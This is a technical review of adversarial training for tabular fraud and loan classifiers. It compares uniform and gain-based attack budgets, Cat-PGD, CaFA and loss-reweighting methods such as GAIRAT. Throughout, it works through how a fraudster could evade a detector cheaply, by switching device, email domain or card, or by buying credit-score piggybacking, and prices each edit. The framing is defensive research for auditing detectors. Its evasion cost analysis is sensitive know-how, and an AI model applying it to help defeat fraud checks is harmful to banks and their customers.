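On the payment data that Kireev and colleagues also used, the numbers rose from 0 to 93.7 and then fell to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues explain the drop by saying that this model relies mostly on features the fraudster can't change. That is probably part of the reason, but their budget also matters, because it lets the attack change each number in the encoded record by at most 0.1. The card type is encoded as a single one among zeros, so after the attack the original card still has at least 0.9 and every other card has at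 most 0.1. The repair step then picks the card with the largest number, which is always the original. As described, this attacker can never switch to another card, even though a fraudster can buy one for about $20. Zeng and colleagues say that their budget is a stress test, not a model of what attacks cost, and they call for budgets based on money and profit.

Other standard attacks have similar trouble with categories. In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) tested five attacks on four kinds of model and eleven datasets. Against neural networks on two mostly categorical datasets, four of the attacks changed most of the numerical features but at most about 1% of the categorical ones. Only PGD regularly changed categories. All three features that a fraudster can change in the payment data are categorical, so a bank that audited its detector with one of the other four attacks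 might find almost no successful attacks and wrongly conclude that the detector was safe.

He and colleagues also measured how noticeable each attack was, using the number of changed features, the distance from the original record, and whether the result looked like an outlier. These measures are useful if a person or a second system inspects the records, but they don't measure what the attack costs.

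Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to estimate the attacker's effort without specifying by hand how hard each change is, because that takes expert knowledge of each new field. Their attack, CaFA, limits each numerical change to a small share of the feature's range, one thirtieth by default. It handles categorical features separately so that it can switch a value from one category to another. To change fewer features, it then freezes the least useful one and reruns the attack, repeating this for as long as it helps. Finally, it adjusts the record to obey rules that a program extracted from the training data. Successful attacks changed 15–30% of the features on average.

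They also tested such attacks on real phishing pages. Using CaFA's output as a guide, they edited the code and addresses of 11 pages that their detector had caught, and got about 55% of them past it. The extracted rules didn't help here, because they had missed some subtle relations between features of a web page. A version of the attack that left out the rules and only kept the number of changes small did at least as well.

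This approach is weak for an audit because it counts changed features but ignores what each change costs. A fake device and a new card each count as one change, although the card costs 200 times as much. The defender also can't subtract a number of features from a gain in dollars. But a defender who doesn't yet know which changes matter could run CaFA first, see which features the successful attacks change, and then find out what those changes cost.

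## Setting each example's attack budget by what it is worth

The prices and gains that a bank gathers for an audit can also set the attack budgets in training. In the standard objective, the simulated attacker may change every input by the same distance. Kireev and colleagues replace the distance with money and give each payment its own limit:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{c(x_i,x_i')\le\varepsilon(x_i)}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\,y_i\big),\qquad \varepsilon(x)=\max(g(x)-\tau,\,0)$$

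As before, c is the evasion cost, g the gain and τ the profit margin. The budget ε(x) is the most a fraudster could spend on payment x and still make the required profit. If a payment is worth less than the margin, its budget is zero and the model trains on the unaltered payment.

Kireev and colleagues' method simulates stronger attacks on examples with high gain, but the loss weight is still 1/n for every payment, so an error on those examples counts no more than before. They describe the method as focusing protection on high-gain examples, which could also describe giving those examples larger loss weights.

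Image researchers also set individual budgets, based on how well the model performs on each image. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) starts with a uniform budget for a few passes through the data, then adjusts each image's budget according to whether the attack on it succeeds. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) ranks images by the model's confidence and sets budgets by rank. Neither rule depends on what an attack would earn, so a $15 payment and a $2,000 payment that were equally difficult for the model would get the same budget.

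### Two payments

A fraudster who wants to keep a $10 profit from each payment has a budget of $257 for a $267 payment (an example from the slides by Kireev and colleagues) and $5 for a $15 payment. At the prices given earlier, changing the device, email domain and card costs $20.30 in total, so the fraudster can afford all three changes for the large payment but only the first two for the small one.

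| Budget in training | Edits simulated on the $267 payment | Edits simulated on the $15 payment |
|---|---|---|
| $10 for both | Device, email | Device, email |
| $30 for both | Device, email, card | Device, email, card |
| Gain minus $10 | Device, email, card | Device, email |

A new card costs the fraudster $20, so with a uniform budget of $10, the detector never trains on the $267 payment with a new card. If that payment goes through, the fraudster keeps $247.

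A uniform budget of $30 closes this gap, but it also trains the detector against someone who spends $20 to steal $15. To resist that attack, the detector has to rely less on card type for small payments. This wastes a trustworthy signal, because nobody would spend $20 to change the card type on a payment that small.

Gain-based budgets avoid both problems as long as the model can treat large and small payments differently. The payment amount is one of the model's inputs, so the model could learn to use card type for payments below about $30 and ignore it for larger ones.

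### Turning categories into numbers

The search used for the audit is too slow for training. According to the slides, it takes one to ten seconds per record. Even at one second, attacking 100,000 records once would take 28 hours, and Kireev and colleagues trained their payment models for 400 passes through the data. PGD is much faster, but it works by making small changes to numbers, and a card type can't be changed by a small amount.

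They get around this with one-hot encoding, which turns a category into a list of numbers with a 1 for the actual value and a 0 for every other value. If the only card types are Visa and MasterCard, Visa becomes (1, 0) and MasterCard becomes (0, 1). They then relax the problem by letting the attack use the points in between, such as (0.5, 0.5), which is half a card change. The price of changing feature i becomes:

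$$\bar c_i = p_i\cdot\tfrac12\sum_j |x'_{ij}-x_{ij}|$$

Here p is the price of the cheapest change to that feature, and j indexes the entries in its list. A complete switch from Visa to MasterCard changes two entries by 1 each, so it costs the full $20, and a halfway switch costs $10.

The relaxed price is never higher than the real one, so every record the fraudster can afford is still within the budget. The points affordable at the relaxed price also form a convex set, which means the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Each point outside the set therefore has exactly one nearest point inside it, which PGD needs for its projection.

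Numerical features have a price per unit, which can differ for increases and decreases. Credit scores don't have a constant price per unit, so Kireev and colleagues encode a score x as log₂(1 − x). Each purchase of credit piggybacking then moves the encoded value by exactly 1.

### Projection and the training loop

When a PGD step takes the total cost over the budget, the projection replaces the record with the nearest affordable one. The affordable changes form a weighted L1 ball, which is the set of all changes whose sizes, each multiplied by its price, add up to no more than the budget. Perez, Ament and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Projection Algorithms onto the Weighted l1 Ball*, give the rule for finding the nearest point:

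$$|\delta_i^{\text{new}}| = \max\big(|\delta_i| - w_i\lambda,\ 0\big)$$

where δ is the change to entry i and w is its price per unit. The number λ is the same for all entries, and the algorithm chooses it so that the total cost exactly equals the budget. Each change shrinks by an amount proportional to its price, and any change that would shrink past zero disappears.

Suppose a PGD step on the $15 payment produces a complete device change, a complete email change and 80% of a card change. This costs $16.30, but the budget is $5. After the projection, the device and email changes are still more than 99% complete, while the card change has fallen from 80% to about 24%. Shrinking the cheap changes would have saved almost nothing, so nearly all of the reduction comes from the card. (In this calculation, w is half the price of a category change, because switching category alters two entries.)

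The full training loop is short:

```
for each batch of records:
    for each record x with label y:
        ε ← max(g(x) − τ, 0)
        δ ← 0
        repeat n times:
            r ← gradient of the loss at x + δ
            δ ← δ + (2ε/n) · r / (sum of |r|)
            δ ← project δ so that it costs at most ε
    update the model on the average loss over all x + δ
```

Kireev and colleagues used a 20-step attack that starts from the original record, whereas the recipe for photographs starts from a random point. The step size grows with the budget, so the attack on the $267 payment takes steps about 51 times as large as the attack on the $15 one does.

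The published loop makes no exception for honest payments, so a large honest payment also gets a large attack budget. A bank that applied the formula strictly would set the gain for honest payments to zero, which would exclude them from the attack.

### Half a card and fifty devices

The relaxation makes the simulated attacker stronger than any real one. A real fraudster can't buy a card with $5, but the simulated attacker can buy a quarter of one. The model must therefore resist partial card changes even on the $15 payment, which undoes some of the benefit of giving that payment a small budget.

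Cheap features cause a larger distortion because nothing in the published algorithm keeps the encoded entries between 0 and 1. A complete device change costs 10 cents, so a budget of $5 lets the attack move the device entries 50 times as far as any real change would. With $257, it can move them 2,570 times as far. A real fraudster has the same options on a $267 payment as on a $2,000 one, but the simulated attack is much stronger on the $2,000 payment. The bank could cap every budget at $20.30 without leaving out any real attack, though that amount would still pay for 203 device changes.

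Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) tightened the relaxation in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*. Their method, Cat-PGD, requires the entries for each category to be non-negative and add up to 1. It also gives each new value its own price. They estimated that a Yahoo address costs 12 cents and an address from the internet provider EarthLink costs $50, whereas the earlier method would use the lowest available price for both. The projection uses a standard algorithm that finds the nearest point satisfying both conditions by alternating between making the entries a valid mixture and bringing the cost within the budget.

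Cat-PGD was more accurate than the earlier relaxation in every setup tested, with and without attacks. The researchers attribute this to more realistic prices. Few fraudsters would pay for an expensive email address, and some domains no longer accept new users, so a detector can keep treating those domains as a sign of an honest payment. The tests used a uniform budget for each model, but the projection doesn't require one. A bank could therefore use Cat-PGD with gain-based budgets, though the tests don't show how well this would work.

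Even Cat-PGD allows a record that is half Visa and half MasterCard. No fraudster could submit one, so it shouldn't count as a successful attack in a test. AURORA, a testing tool from *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026), classes such a record as invalid. The constrained versions of its attacks set the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0.

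Training on impossible records can still be useful if it teaches the model to resist possible ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this in three fields in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. Training on unrealistic examples protected botnet detectors effectively, but it helped text classifiers and malware detectors little or not at all, even when the researchers generated more examples. The examples helped most when they moved the input in the same direction as a realistic attack and about as far. A partial card change goes in the right direction but may not go far enough, so it matters that Kireev and colleagues tested their hardened models with the graph search, which makes only complete changes.

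### Choosing the profit margin

With only three prices, the margin mostly determines which payments get any protection and which get full protection. At a margin of $10, payments below $10 get no simulated attack. Those between $10.30 and $30 get device and email changes, and those of $30.30 or more get every possible edit. Raising the margin raises each threshold by the same amount.

Kireev and colleagues trained payment models with margins from zero to $500. With a $500 margin, a fraudulent payment of $450 gets no simulated attack, even though a 30-cent edit might get it through and earn the fraudster $449.70.

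If training worked perfectly, every attack would earn less than the margin, so the margin is the profit per attack the bank is willing to tolerate. It doesn't limit the bank's total loss, because a fraudster could make any number of attacks that each earn less than the margin. A margin of zero would cover every profitable attack, but would also give the largest budgets, which tend to reduce accuracy the most.

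A sensible starting margin is the amount a fraudster must spend on every payment regardless of edits, such as the price of the stolen card details. If that amount is at least $5, a $5 margin excludes no attack worth making, and it is safer to guess the amount too low than too high.

For home loans, the margins ranged from $300,000 to $800,000, and a loan worth less than the margin got no simulated attack. A dishonest borrower is unlikely to turn down a profit of $250,000. These margins make more sense as a way to limit the loss of accuracy than as estimates of the profit borrowers would require.

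### When the attack changes the gain

If the fraudster can choose the amount of a payment, a budget based on the original amount leaves out some profitable attacks. In the test that Kireev and colleagues ran, each dollar added to a payment cost the fraudster a dollar. At that price, a fraudster could raise the $15 payment to $500 and still have $5 for other edits. Lowering a payment reduces the budget by a dollar for each dollar taken off. The fraudster with the $267 payment could lower it to $30.30, make all three other edits, and still earn $10. Training with fixed amounts doesn't cover either attack.

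In that test, gain-based training still made the models more robust than an undefended one. But a lower margin no longer reliably gave more protection, and some models trained with high margins did better than those trained with low ones. Kireev and colleagues suspect this happened because training had assumed a constant gain.

A bank could instead let the simulated attacker change the amount during training. Increases would be free, and each dollar of decrease would cost the attacker a dollar. The method can nearly handle this because it already allows different costs for increases and decreases. Free increases would need an upper limit, or the attack could raise the amount forever.

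### Carrying the protection over to tree models

PGD needs gradients, so it can't directly harden models made of decision trees, which often outperform neural networks on tabular data. Kireev and colleagues (2023) work around this by hardening part of a neural network and passing that part to the trees.

They transfer the network's first layer, which replaces each category with a list of learned numbers called an embedding. Training alternates between steps that update the rest of the network on unaltered records and steps that update the embeddings on records attacked with Cat-PGD, keeping the other part fixed each time. This concentrates the robustness in the embeddings, whereas ordinary adversarial training would spread it across the network.

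Even if the embeddings of values that a fraudster can easily swap end up close together, a tree can still separate them. The next step is therefore to group nearby embeddings and replace each one with its group's average. If Gmail and Yahoo end up in the same group, the tree receives the same input for both, so switching between them doesn't change its prediction. After that, the trees need only ordinary training.

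Merging the embeddings was essential. On a dataset of fraudulent bank-account applications, a simple tree model classified 48.3% of attacked records correctly with unmerged embeddings and up to 70.9% with merged ones, while accuracy on unaltered records fell from 74.9% to 71.6%. Merging random embeddings didn't help, so the robustness came from the training and not just from having fewer categories.

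On the card payments, robust embeddings raised the accuracy of LightGBM, a popular tree-based model, from 53.9% to 78.5% under attacks with a $10 budget. Its clean accuracy fell from 81.2% to 79.3%. The trade-off was much worse on a third dataset, of simulated card purchases, where accuracy under attack rose by 2.6 percentage points and clean accuracy fell by 3.5.

These models also used uniform budgets, and gain-based budgets might not transfer well because an email domain has the same embedding in a $15 payment as in a $2,000 one. If training merges two card types because fraudsters can switch between them on large payments, the trees also lose the distinction on small payments, where it was still useful. A bank could avoid this by training separate embeddings for small and large payments, but it would have less data for each.

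### Passing attacks through engineered features

Most fraud detectors also use features calculated from other records, such as the number of payments a card has made in the past 24 hours. A fraudster can't edit this count directly, but can change it by using another card or waiting a day. An attack that changes only the count may produce a record that no sequence of real payments could create.

*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. The simulated fraudster edits only the raw payment, and the program updates the features calculated from it. Some updates are exact. For example, if the past hour's payments on a card total $1,200 and the fraudster lowers the current one from $100 to $50, the total becomes $1,150.

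Changing the time of a payment is harder, because different payments then fall within the past hour or day. For totals over many payments, such as a large shop's monthly sales, the program looks up the average value at the new time. For totals over a few payments, it uses a regression model trained to predict how a delay would change them. Some of these predictions were poor, so Melo and colleagues removed those features, which did not significantly reduce the detector's performance.

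They tested this on about 34 million online card payments. They attacked a LightGBM fraud detector with a greedy search, trained it further on the successful attacks, and repeated the cycle until it stopped improving. The search tries only complete changes, never fractional ones. The method was computationally practical partly because they attacked just 5% of the fraudulent training payments in each round, and no honest ones.

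They based their performance measure on how much fraud the detector caught while flagging at most 1% of honest payments. Moderate attacks lowered the undefended model's score by about 30%, and the strongest ones reduced it to the level of guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage but lowered the score on unattacked payments by 4–7%.

The simulated fraudster had the same spending limit for every payment. Basing the limit on the potential gain from each payment would be a simple change to the search, but the limit and the gain would need to be in the same units. Melo and colleagues used interviews with fraud experts to assign points to the fraudster's actions, such as 3 for disguising the network connection and 49 for switching to a completely new card. A bank would have to convert these points into dollars before it could compare them with the amount of a payment.

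In their attack, switching to a new card replaces several columns at once and resets the card's history, so a count of recent payments goes back to 1. In the price list that Kireev and colleagues used, $20 changes only the card type. If a detector relies on card history, that list underestimates what a fraudster gets for $20, and training will leave out the reset even with a large budget.

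## What the tests of gain-based budgets found

Kireev and colleagues compared gain-based budgets with uniform ones by training TabNet models with each kind of budget on two datasets, the card payments and about 300,000 home-loan applications. They then attacked every model with a cost-bounded adversary, which has the same spending limit for every example, and with a utility-bounded adversary, whose limit rises with the gain.

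| | Payments | Home loans |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform budgets in training | $1, $3, $10, $30 | $1, $10, $100, $1,000, $10,000 |
| Profit margins in training | $0 to $500 | $300,000 to $800,000 |
| Clean accuracy, undefended | 75.5% | 68.0% |
| Clean accuracy, changeable features masked | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| Accuracy of guessing | 50.0% | 50.1% |

The masked model receives a zero in place of every feature the attacker can change, so none of the listed edits can change its output. A hardened model is therefore useful only if it is more robust than the undefended model and more accurate than the masked one. The masked model was less accurate than the undefended one by 7 percentage points on payments and 12.4 on loans. On the bot accounts the gap was only 0.2 points, so Kireev and colleagues tested no defences there.

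The tests used the graph search to attack the models. Against TabNet on the payment data, the graph search succeeded more often than PGD and found cheaper attacks, even when PGD had 1,000 steps, so it is a fairly demanding test for models trained with 20-step PGD.

The accuracy figures are useful for comparing these models, but they don't show how well any of them would work in a bank. Guessing gets half the answers right, which suggests that the test data contained about as many frauds as honest payments. In practice, fraud is rare and false alarms matter more. A detector that classified 70% of each kind of payment correctly would flag 30% of honest payments, whereas Melo and colleagues allowed their detector to flag 1%. Undefended boosted decision trees were also more accurate on payments than undefended TabNet, reaching 83%, so a bank that uses them would lose several points of accuracy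 by switching to TabNet, even before hardening it.

### The four pairings

| Budgets in training | Attacker | Payments | Home loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Cost-bounded | Attacker profits only by spending more than the training budget | Same |
| Gain-based | Utility-bounded | Attacker succeeds only by accepting less profit than the training margin | Similar, but some attacks get through when the training margin is below $500,000 |
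| Gain-based | Cost-bounded | More robust than undefended, especially with low margins | Same, with a larger effect; even high margins help considerably |
| Uniform | Utility-bounded | Larger budgets help more, but at $30 the masked model is preferable | Hardly any help; with a $4,000 budget, the attacker's average utility rises |

Each defence works against the attacker it assumes, provided the defender gets the scale of the attacker's budget right. When a model trained against a $10 budget faced an attacker who could spend $1,000, the attacker made a large profit.

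The result for low margins on loans is odd, because a lower margin means training against a stronger simulated attack, which should stop more attackers. The relaxation used in training may explain it. With a margin of $300,000, a $900,000 loan gets a budget of $600,000, enough to change the weekday of the application six million times at ten cents each. Training on records altered with budgets this large may teach the model little about real edits.

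Gain-based budgets work better than uniform ones when the defender guesses the attacker's objective wrongly. They improved robustness against cost-bounded attackers on both datasets, while uniform budgets failed against utility-bounded attackers on loans. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend gain-based budgets to a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants. In their conference talk, they said margins between $0 and $50 gave the strongest gain-based defences for payments.

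### On payments, the two attackers are nearly the same

The payment data provides little evidence about which attacker to train against. Uniform budgets of $1, $3 and $10 all cover the same real edits, a new device and a new email domain. A budget of $30 covers every edit on the list. A utility-bounded attacker with no minimum profit can also afford every edit on any payment above $20.30.

The attacks on undefended models confirm that the two attackers are similar on payments. Averaged over three kinds of model, the attacker succeeded on 56.57% of payments with a $30 limit and on 56.22% with a limit equal to the payment. On the bot accounts, the attacker succeeded 85.35% of the time with a $10,000 limit but only 21.63% of the time with a limit of one dollar per follower. No defences were tested on that dataset, where the two attackers differed most.

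The masked model ignores the three changeable features, so it resists every edit on the list, and it still gets 68.5% of payments right. If the model trained with a $30 budget does no better, the need for robustness can't fully explain its poor accuracy. Much of the loss probably comes from the training method, which lets $30 pay for 300 device changes.

### On loans, the budgets differ in size

The loan results are the main evidence that uniform training fails against attackers who care about profit. But the comparison changes two things at once, because gain-based budgets are both uneven and far larger than any of the uniform budgets.

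The largest uniform budget was $10,000. With a margin of $500,000, loans of $300,000, $600,000 and $900,000 get gain-based budgets of $0, $100,000 and $400,000. These budgets average about $167,000, nearly 17 times the largest uniform budget. Even with a margin of $800,000, a $900,000 loan gets a budget of $100,000.

An applicant could change everything on the price list except income and credit scores for a total of $4,340.50, so budgets above $10,000 only buy more income and better credit scores. Under the formula for credit piggybacking, $10,000 raises a score from 0.5 to 0.75, while $100,000 raises it to 0.9995. Training with uniform budgets never included an applicant who had bought a score that close to perfect, but the utility-bounded attacker in the tests could afford one on almost any large loan.

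The failure of uniform training on loans looks much like that of the $10 model against an attacker with $1,000. In both cases, the defender trained against an attacker with much less to spend than the real one. Kireev and colleagues also ran preliminary tests with an attacker who seeks the largest profit but has the same spending limit for every example. The results differed only marginally from those for the cost-bounded adversary, so the spending limit seems to matter more in these tests than whether the attacker seeks profit.

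Budget size could also explain why gain-based models did well against cost-bounded attackers on loans. Those attackers could spend at most $10,000, and for some loans the models had trained against attackers with budgets many times as large.

Comparison with a uniform budget that has the same average would help separate the two explanations. In the three-loan example, the developer would train one model with budgets of zero, $100,000 and $400,000, and another with a budget of $167,000 for every loan. If the second model resisted the same attacks at the same clean accuracy, uneven budgets would have added nothing.

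Even that comparison would not isolate the effect of tying budgets to gain. With gain-based budgets, every loan below the margin goes into training unaltered, so the model learns from a mixture of clean and attacked records. That mixture might preserve accuracy regardless of which loans are clean. To test this, the developer could shuffle the gain-based budgets among the loans, so that the $300,000 loan might get the $400,000 budget and the $900,000 loan might get none. Shuffling would remove the link between budget and gain but keep the average budget and the share of clean records the same. If the original assignment still did better, the improvement would come from that link.

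### Comparing models with equal accuracy

Kireev and colleagues plot each model's accuracy against how well the attacker does, and these curves are the best reply to the objection that gain-based training adds robustness only by giving up more accuracy. Against utility-bounded attackers, gain-based budgets consistently leave the attacker with less utility than uniform budgets do at the same accuracy, on both datasets. Against cost-bounded attackers the results are mixed. Uniform budgets do better when the attacker has little to spend, and gain-based budgets do better when the attacker has the most.

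That is evidence for gain-based budgets. Large budgets may well explain why the gain-based models are robust, but they probably don't explain why the models are accurate. A uniform budget of $167,000 would train the model to expect every applicant to have bought a nearly perfect credit score. The model would have to stop relying on credit scores almost entirely, and its accuracy would probably drop towards the masked model's 55.6%.

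The curves don't show whether the accuracy comes from matching budgets to gains or from leaving many records unaltered. They also measure the attacker's utility as an average over successful attacks, which favours a defence that concentrates on large loans.

In the most striking result for gain-based budgets, training with a margin of $1 million reduced the success rate of attacks on loans by 40% without affecting accuracy. This raises the same question about clean records, because only loans above $1 million get any simulated attack at that margin. Most loans are probably smaller, since utility-bounded attacks on undefended models earned an average of only $200,000 to $400,000. The model therefore probably trained mainly on unaltered applications, so it isn't surprising that it kept its accuracy.

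The drop in attack success is harder to explain because Kireev and colleagues don't specify which attacker the 40% refers to. If that attacker also targets smaller loans, the protection must have spread from the few largest loans to the rest. This is plausible, since the model uses the same parameters for every loan, but it would mean that the benefit didn't depend on giving each loan a budget based on the attacker's potential gain. If the attacker wanted only very large profits, the result is closer to what the method is meant to achieve, but it applies to far fewer loans.

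### Did uniform training make things worse?

Kireev and colleagues conclude that uniform training can reduce robustness against an attacker who cares about profit. Their example is the loan model trained with a $4,000 budget, where the attacker's average utility rose. Because of how the average is calculated, it could rise even if the attacker's total profit fell.

Cheaper evasion probably can't explain much of the rise. Attackers with a limit of $10,000 could already make hundreds of thousands of dollars per loan from undefended models, so spending less could add only a few thousand dollars per loan. If the rise was larger than that, the successful attacks must have shifted towards larger loans.

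Either the smaller loans became safer or the larger ones became easier to attack. Making the smaller loans too expensive to attack, which is the simplest way to protect them, would barely have changed the average. If training raised every evasion cost to just above $4,000, an attacker who insists on a profit of $300,000 would give up only the loans between $300,000 and $304,000. The average covers only the loans that the model gets right before any attack, and training could also have changed which loans those are.

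Kireev and colleagues also plot the success rate, and multiplying it by the average would largely settle whether uniform training does harm. Without that calculation, the $4,000 model is only weak evidence of harm. The finding that uniform training did little good on loans doesn't depend on the average, because the success rate hardly improved either.

The parameter table also omits the $4,000 and $1 million loan models, which appear only in the text and a caption. The table lists uniform loan budgets of $1,000 and $10,000 but nothing between them, and its highest margin is $800,000. Either the table is incomplete or the text describes models from a different round of training. Anyone repeating the two most quotable loan results would have to guess some of the settings.

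### When the attacker can change the amount

In all of these tests, the attacker can't change the gain. When Kireev and colleagues let the attacker raise the amount of a payment, both kinds of training still helped. A larger uniform budget still gave more protection, but a lower margin no longer reliably did.

The assumption of constant gain can't be the whole explanation, because uniform training didn't let the attacker change the amount either. The difference may be that gain-based training encourages the model to treat large and small payments differently. This is intended and harmless as long as the amount is fixed, but once the attacker can edit the amount, the model is relying on a feature that was never attacked during training. How strongly the model relies on it could vary between training runs, which would explain why the margin stopped predicting the result.

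For a bank whose customers choose their own amounts, this weakens the case for gain-based budgets more than the average results suggest. The bank couldn't assume that a stricter margin was safer. It would have to attack each candidate model with variable amounts and choose between the models based on the results.

### Later tests

No one appears to have independently replicated the gain-based results. The closest later work does not test gain-based budgets. *TabularBench* (2024) compares more than 200 tabular models across five tasks in finance, healthcare and security, but its seven defences are inspired by image research. Melo and colleagues showed that adversarial training can protect a fraud detector on a much larger set of payments, but they used the same spending limit for each payment.

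In later work on robust embeddings, Kireev and colleagues returned to the payment data and added two datasets, but trained and attacked each model with the same uniform budget. Cat-PGD outperformed their earlier relaxation in those tests, so the published results for gain-based budgets come from a training method that its developers have since improved on. Cat-PGD might help gain-based budgets more than uniform ones, because the old relaxation allows the most unrealistic edits when budgets are large. Or it might narrow the gap between the two, if unrealistic edits also caused part of the trouble with uniform budgets.

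The later study supports judging a budget by the edits it can buy. On payments, accuracy fell steeply as the budget approached $1, then changed very little until the attacker could afford more expensive email addresses, when it fell again.

Kireev and colleagues also point out that in some applications even a small drop in accuracy would cost more than the attacks that adversarial training prevents. They suggest using the utility-based approach to measure this trade-off, but leave it to future work. Neither study reports the defender's total loss, which this comparison would need.

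## Weighting the training loss by difficulty or by harm

Besides changing an example's attack budget, a developer can change how much its error counts. The weighted objective gives each example its own loss weight w:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ w_i\max_{c(x_i,x_i')\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\,y_i\big)$$

Setting every weight to 1 gives uniform training. Developers usually scale the weights to average 1, since doubling all of them only makes each training step larger. A weight of 3 works like putting three copies of the example in the training set.

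A fixed weight doesn't change the simulated attack. It only affects the update that follows, where an example with a weight of 3 contributes three times as much to the gradient. The weighting matters when making one example harder to attack makes another easier.

But a large weight can't make up for a small budget. Suppose a bank trains with a uniform budget of $10 and gives a $2,000 payment a weight of 100. The simulated attacker still can't afford a new card, so the model may miss a fraudster who buys one. The weight could even make this evasion easier, by pushing the model to rely more on card type because the simulated attacker can't fully change it.

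The formula for the defender's loss shows how weights and budgets fit together. A payment's gain appears in it twice, first in the condition that makes the attack worthwhile (c < g) and then as the amount lost. Budgets deal with the condition and weights with the amount, so the natural objective for a bank would use both:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ g_i\max_{c(x_i,x_i')\le g_i-\tau}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\,y_i\big)$$

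With two classes, the usual training loss (in base-2 logarithms) is at least 1 whenever the model is wrong. Summed over fraudulent payments worth at least τ, this objective is therefore at least 1/n times the money lost to attacks within the budgets. Kireev and colleagues used gains only to set budgets. Most researchers who study weights keep a single budget and base the weights on how easy an example is to attack or how harmful a kind of mistake would be.

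### Weights by difficulty

The best-known method of the first kind is GAIRAT, from *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020). The paper observes that networks large enough to fit clean photographs perfectly still can't fit attacked ones. After 100 passes through CIFAR-10, even large networks hardly reached zero error on attacked training images, and a slightly larger attack budget made the error much worse. The paper argues that a model that can't resist every attack should concentrate on the examples closest to being misclassified.

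GAIRAT measures closeness by counting the PGD steps needed to flip an example. If this takes κ steps out of a maximum of K, the weight before rescaling is:

$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

The developer chooses λ, and a very large value makes all the weights equal. With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that flips after three steps gets a weight of 0.98, one that flips after five gets 0.5, and one that flips after seven gets 0.02. An image that never flips gets a weight near zero. In the main experiments, the weights stayed equal for the first 30 passes, because step counts are not very informative when the model is barely trained.

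"Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training" (GAIRAT) argues that explicit weights are useful even though hard examples already have larger losses. Its reason is that adversarial training teaches the model to avoid large losses on attacked images, so the loss becomes a poorer guide to which images still matter.

*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) objects to counting steps because the count takes only a few values and depends on the route the attack follows. In one case, ordinary PGD failed to get an image misclassified in 50 steps because it got stuck after about 14, while an improved version succeeded after about 14. GAIRAT would have treated that image as safe. The paper's method, MAIL, instead uses the probabilistic margin, which is the model's probability for the true label minus its highest probability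 for any other label. If the model gives probabilities of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", the margin is 0.2 if the image shows a cat and −0.2 if it shows a dog. MAIL gives larger weights to images with smaller margins.

Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, also used this margin, but began with the attacker. Standard tests attack every image equally, whereas a real attacker could concentrate on the vulnerable ones. When they simulated such an attacker, the accuracy of an ordinary adversarially trained network fell from 53.38% to 19.78%. They then trained a network with weights of

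$$w=e^{-\alpha\cdot\text{margin}}$$

where α is a positive number. Here the weight changes as the attack changes the margin, so training learns the weights along with the model. Accuracy rose to 23.62% against the selective attacker and 54.10% against the ordinary one. The first improvement is real but small, and the selective attacker still won most of the time.

This attacker resembles a fraudster who can make only a limited number of attacks. If every payment is worth the same, the fraudster profits most from the payments that most easily evade detection, so it makes sense to give those more weight in training. If payments differ in value, the weights should also reflect how much the fraudster gains from each one.

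### Raising the weakest class

Other methods give one weight to each class. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, report that a standard adversarially trained network correctly classified 71.9% of attacked ships but only 21.2% of attacked cats, even though the training data had equal numbers of each. They suggest this is because cats look like the dogs, deer and birds in the same dataset, while ships look less like any other class.

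Their method, CODAT, looks for the class weights that make the model's average loss as high as possible, then trains the model to lower that average. If the weights could take any values, the worst class would get all the weight. CODAT therefore limits how far they can move from equality. With K classes, average attacked losses R and weights that add up to 1, the limit can take this form:

$$K\sum_{k}\Big(w_k-\frac1K\Big)^2\le\rho$$

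The largest possible weighted loss is the average loss across classes plus √ρ times its standard deviation, as long as no weight falls to zero. Training on this loss therefore penalises both a high average loss and uneven losses across classes. For example, if three classes have losses of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and ρ is 0.24, their weights are 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53.

This unevenness appears in many networks. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) examined 17 robust CIFAR-10 models and found that "cat" was the weakest class in 76% of them. Across those models and five others trained on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the more robust models tended to be more uneven across classes. A developer who tracks only average robustness could therefore miss a growing gap.

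Zhi and colleagues argue that skilled attackers will find the weak classes, such as cats, and target them. That is a good reason to protect cats if fooling the model about a cat is worth as much as fooling it about a ship, but CODAT has no information about whether this is true.

### What happened when others attacked GAIRAT

On the final version of each network, GAIRAT's published accuracy under 20-step PGD was 53.76%, compared with 46.73% for plain adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was only about one point lower. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) retrained the model from the public code and changed one detail of the attack.

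A classifier computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Hitaj and colleagues multiplied the logits by 10 before the attack computed its loss. The same label still has the highest score, so the model's predictions stay the same, but the gradients that PGD follows change.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Ordinary PGD | PGD with logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
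| Plain adversarial training | 86.62% | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| GAIRAT | 85.49% | 53.76% | 43.89% |

The first two columns are the published figures and the last is from the re-test. Multiplying the logits made the attack weaker against plain training and much stronger against GAIRAT. GAIRAT was about three points worse than the method it was meant to improve when each is judged by the more damaging attack in its row.

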